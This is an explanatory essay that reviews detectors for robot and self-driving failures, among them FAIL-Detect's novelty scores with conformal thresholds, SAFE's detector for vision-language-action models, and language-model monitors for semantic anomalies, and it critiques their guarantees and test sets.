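*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robots that learn tasks by imitating people. Even a simple task, such as putting a square nut on a peg, can fail in many ways. The robot may miss the nut, drop it early or late, or leave it tilted on the peg. FAIL-Detect learns only from successful runs, so it doesn't need examples of each failure.

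At regular steps during a run, it scores how unfamiliar the situation looks. The most consistent of the scores that Xu and colleagues tried is called logpZO. It uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise. An observation *O* is a list of numbers summarising the camera images and the robot's position. Training mixes each observation with noise *Z* in varying proportions *s*,

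$$O_s = O + s(Z - O)$$

and teaches the network to predict the direction $Z - O$ from the mixture. During a run, the network takes one step from the new observation towards noise and sums the squares of the result:

$$\hat{Z} = O + f(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert \hat{Z} \rVert^2$$

The result should resemble ordinary noise for a familiar observation, but the network's prediction tends to be inaccurate for an unfamiliar one, which makes the sum larger.

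FAIL-Detect computes a novelty score, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge by treating failure detection as out-of-distribution detection over time. It therefore catches a failure only if the failing run looks different from successful ones. Unlike in usual novelty detection, they judge the score by whether the robot failed rather than by whether anything was new.

#### A threshold from conformal prediction

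Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which turns past scores into a guarantee without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The National Academies committee describes its use with classifiers, where it produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

In a simple version for robots, developers record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%.

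FAIL-Detect's threshold also changes during the run, because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others:

$$\text{threshold}(t) = \mu(t) + h\, w(t)$$

Here $\mu(t)$ is the average score at time *t* in one group of successful runs, and $w(t)$ allows for how much scores vary. For each run in a second group, developers find the largest amount by which its score rose above $\mu(t)$, in units of $w(t)$. They then choose *h* so that 95% of those runs stay below the threshold throughout.

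This calculation uses no failed runs, so the guarantee doesn't cover how often the detector catches failures. A detector that ignored the robot and drew random numbers could also meet the guarantee, flagging 5% of runs whether they succeeded or failed. The same limit applies to any threshold set from familiar data alone.

The guarantee also requires a minimum number of successful runs. With *n* runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that a threshold based on their scores can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% throughout, which requires at least 19 runs. Simulation supplied hundreds of runs for most thresholds, but on real robots, five of the eight thresholds had only 12 to 18 runs for setting *h*. With 12 runs, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is about 8%.

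#### How many failures it caught

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They also made fairly mild changes to the conditions as a stand-in for real novelty. In simulation, they moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through a run, as if somebody had bumped it. On the real robots, they pulled the towel during folding, started with a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula, or supplied a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones.

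They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. If the false alarm rate were 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that the detector caught 57% of failures.

Xu and colleagues could identify the best score for each setting because they had recorded failures there. A developer without failure data would have to pick one score in advance. Choosing logpZO would be sensible, but it came first in only slightly more than half of the simulated comparisons.

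On the real robots, Xu and colleagues set thresholds from runs under familiar conditions and then changed the conditions. The false alarm rate rose well above 5% for some detectors, which flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. This is expected, because the theoretical guarantee covers only runs like those used to set the threshold.

They also tried setting a new threshold from successful runs in each changed setting. This addresses the problem for a green towel, because somebody can hand the robot one 20 times, but nobody has successful runs for a change they didn't foresee.

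Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged successes should perhaps count as failures because the robot was slow or jerky. That may be right, but developers could excuse almost any false alarm this way unless they defined failure before seeing which runs set off the alarm.

This approach can also detect a failure too late to prevent it. In one example, the alarm goes off as the nut slips out of the gripper. A robot can usually pick up a nut and try again, but a car can't undo a collision. Uber's system in Tempe detected the emergency too late to avoid a collision.

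### Learning from failures on other tasks

Robots that carry out many tasks pose a further problem for FAIL-Detect's approach. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the drawer", and produces the robot's movements. Users will often give it instructions it hasn't practised, so a detector that treated every unfamiliar situation as a failure would interrupt it constantly. *SAFE* (2025), which proposes a failure detector for these models, reports that they succeed on about 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30–60% at new ones.

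That detector learns from both successes and failures. It is a small network that uses the robot model's internal features to estimate whether a run is failing. Each training run needs a label only for whether it succeeded, not for when it went wrong. The researchers tested the detector on tasks left out of its training, which is the held-out-class protocol with tasks in place of classes.

The table gives average AUROCs over four sets of simulated tests:

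| Detector | Tasks in its training | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, feed-forward network | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| logpZO, adapted | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |

All five do about equally well on the tasks they trained on, but SAFE is ahead by about 4 percentage points on held-out tasks. However, the comparison with logpZO doesn't directly test FAIL-Detect. The researchers trained one logpZO model on successes and another on failures, subtracted their scores, and applied both to the robot model's features instead of its observations.

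In the simulated benchmark LIBERO, the simulator stopped each run as soon as the robot succeeded but let failed runs continue to a time limit. A detector could have told failures from successes perfectly just by measuring how long each run lasted. To prevent this, the researchers scored every run of a task at the same point in time.

The results were much worse on a real robot arm. The researchers designed 13 tasks, recorded 30 successes and 30 failures of each, and held out three tasks at a time. SAFE did best on the held-out tasks but scored no higher than 0.64, and the next-best method scored 0.603. Nearest neighbours had reached 0.80 on the tasks it trained on.

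The paper offers a plausible explanation. In some simulated tests, failed runs from different tasks ended up in the same region of the robot model's feature space, partly because the robot kept failing the same way, with its arm drifting into strange positions. Failures on the real robot were more varied and did not share a region. So failures on one task help a detector catch failures on another if the failures are similar, which is the representativeness assumption applied to failures.

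The gap may also arise because the held-out tasks were new to the failure detector but not always to the robot. The robot models tested on LIBERO had received extra training on that benchmark, presumably including the tasks held out from the detector. On the real arm, the researchers gave the robot model no demonstrations of the 13 tasks. The lower score is therefore probably the better guide to how the detector would do when a user asks for something new.

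SAFE also uses conformal thresholds, set from successful runs of its training tasks. On held-out tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level in two of five benchmarks and exceeded it in the other three. SAFE still uses the method as a principled way to choose a threshold, but without a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

### Asking a language model whether a scene is odd

Neither detector would help much when every object is familiar and the robot confidently does the wrong thing. A Tesla once encountered a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The object detector had made no mistake, since they were real traffic lights, but a person would know at once to ignore them.

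Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call this a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of individually familiar things. The pickup towed backwards in Phoenix is arguably another. Since language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing, Elhafsi and colleagues asked whether one could identify such scenes without any examples from the car. Their monitor repeats the following steps twice a second:

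1. An object detector lists what the camera shows, with some context, such as "near the road".
2. Software inserts the list into a prompt that describes the car's task and asks about each object in turn.
3. The language model, text-davinci-003 from OpenAI, reasons through whether anything in the scene could cause unsafe or unexpected behaviour.

Normal traffic lights should pass this check, while lights on a truck should not. The monitor doesn't need access to the car's training data, which is an advantage over distance-based detectors.

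But the language model can only reason about what the list contains. Elhafsi and colleagues wrote the object detector's vocabulary themselves, pairing types of object with descriptions of where they might be. If "Onewheel" isn't in the vocabulary, one might be listed as "skateboard near the road", with no indication that it is self-propelled. The prompt can also include examples of common pitfalls, but someone has to foresee them.

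#### Handmade scenes

For testing, Elhafsi and colleagues built scenes by hand in a driving simulator called CARLA:

| Scene | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | 10 |
| Ordinary traffic lights | 10 |
| Stop sign pictured on a billboard or poster | 16 |
| Traffic light carried on a truck | 18 |
| Aeroplane, boat, elephant, robot or train in the next lane | 15 |

The false signals made the simulated car stop in the middle of junctions or on the freeway. Elhafsi and colleagues conclude that the monitor can effectively recognise semantic anomalies and that its output largely matches human judgement.

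There are too few scenes to estimate an error rate for ordinary driving. The 49 anomalous scenes contain seven kinds of anomaly, counting each strange object as its own kind. If those seven were a random sample, a monitor that caught them all could still miss up to 35% of kinds. A monitor with no false alarms in the 20 ordinary scenes could still raise false alarms in up to 14% of ordinary scenes. At two checks a second, even one false alarm per 100 checks would mean 72 an hour.

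The anomalies may not have been new to the language model either. Elhafsi and colleagues took the traffic lights and the billboard from real incidents that people had described or filmed and posted online, so a model trained on internet text could have learned about either one.

They also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a learned network. The monitor still tended to flag things a person would find odd, but the network's failures were often erratic and had little to do with those things. A language model that is good at predicting what would confuse a person may still be poor at predicting what will make a neural network fail. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument for checking monitors against a model's actual errors.

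#### A fast monitor and a slow one

A large language model can take seconds to answer, and a car at 45 miles an hour covers about 20 metres each second. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this delay by pairing a fast monitor with a slower language model. The monitor converts each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings of normal observations. If the observation looks unusual, the language model assesses whether the anomaly matters. Meanwhile, the robot follows a plan that keeps its safe fallback options open.

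The fast monitor again compares a distance score with a threshold, but its features come from a model trained on far more than driving data. In the driving tests, which reused Elhafsi and colleagues' scenes, a monitor using embeddings of the object detector's plain descriptions did not beat step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images. The researchers then tried embedding the images directly.

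Combining the monitors reduces false alarms, but the slow monitor can also dismiss a real danger that the fast one flagged. Suppose the fast monitor flags 5% of ordinary scenes and 90% of dangerous ones, and the slow one correctly judges 90% of the flagged scenes of each kind. Then 0.5% of ordinary scenes end in a false alarm, but the pair catches 81% of dangerous scenes. The slow monitor can't correct the fast one's misses because it never receives those scenes.

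### Whether broad pretraining leaves less to foresee

Dietterich is fairly optimistic about large pretrained models. He thinks pretraining on everything available lets a system represent nearly everything its designers know of. A Onewheel would still be novel, but the model should have the features to represent it and tell it apart from known objects. That would partly satisfy the assumption in the National Academies' Finding 3-7 that the training data vary in the ways that matter.

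This would be a large improvement, because people already knew about many of the things that were new to the system, such as the unlisted stream insects and the towed pickup. A model that had learned what entomologists and tow-truck drivers know would have fewer gaps than one trained on a single company's recordings.

Dietterich adds that what such models have learned "may be unreliable". For example, Hodge and colleagues explain that a model may not learn a rare traffic sign if it appears in only a few training images. The same could be true of something mentioned in only a few web pages. Li and colleagues also found that larger models trained on more data still make many detection errors.

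Checking what a large model has learned is also difficult. Existing verification methods try to prove properties of a network mathematically, but the National Academies committee considers it infeasible to scale them up enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for large models.

Pretraining data also end at a certain date. A broadly trained model from 2018 might have had better features for recognising a COVID-19 X-ray as unusual, but developers could not have measured the improvement before the disease appeared.

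Broad pretraining also makes novelty harder to define. Checking that a kind of object is absent from the training data is easy for a model trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes but nearly impossible for one trained on much of the internet. If the company doesn't disclose the training data, outsiders can't check at all. Good benchmark results might then show only that the model has memorized the objects in the benchmark, not that it can handle new ones.

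Testers can partly avoid this by using things that first appeared after the model's training data were collected. Those tests have to be replaced whenever the company trains a new version, and testers need to know the cutoff date. With Guérin and colleagues' approach, a tester can count a model's errors without knowing what it trained on. But the tester still has to find inputs unusual enough to cause new errors, and the easiest ones to think of are ones people have already written about.
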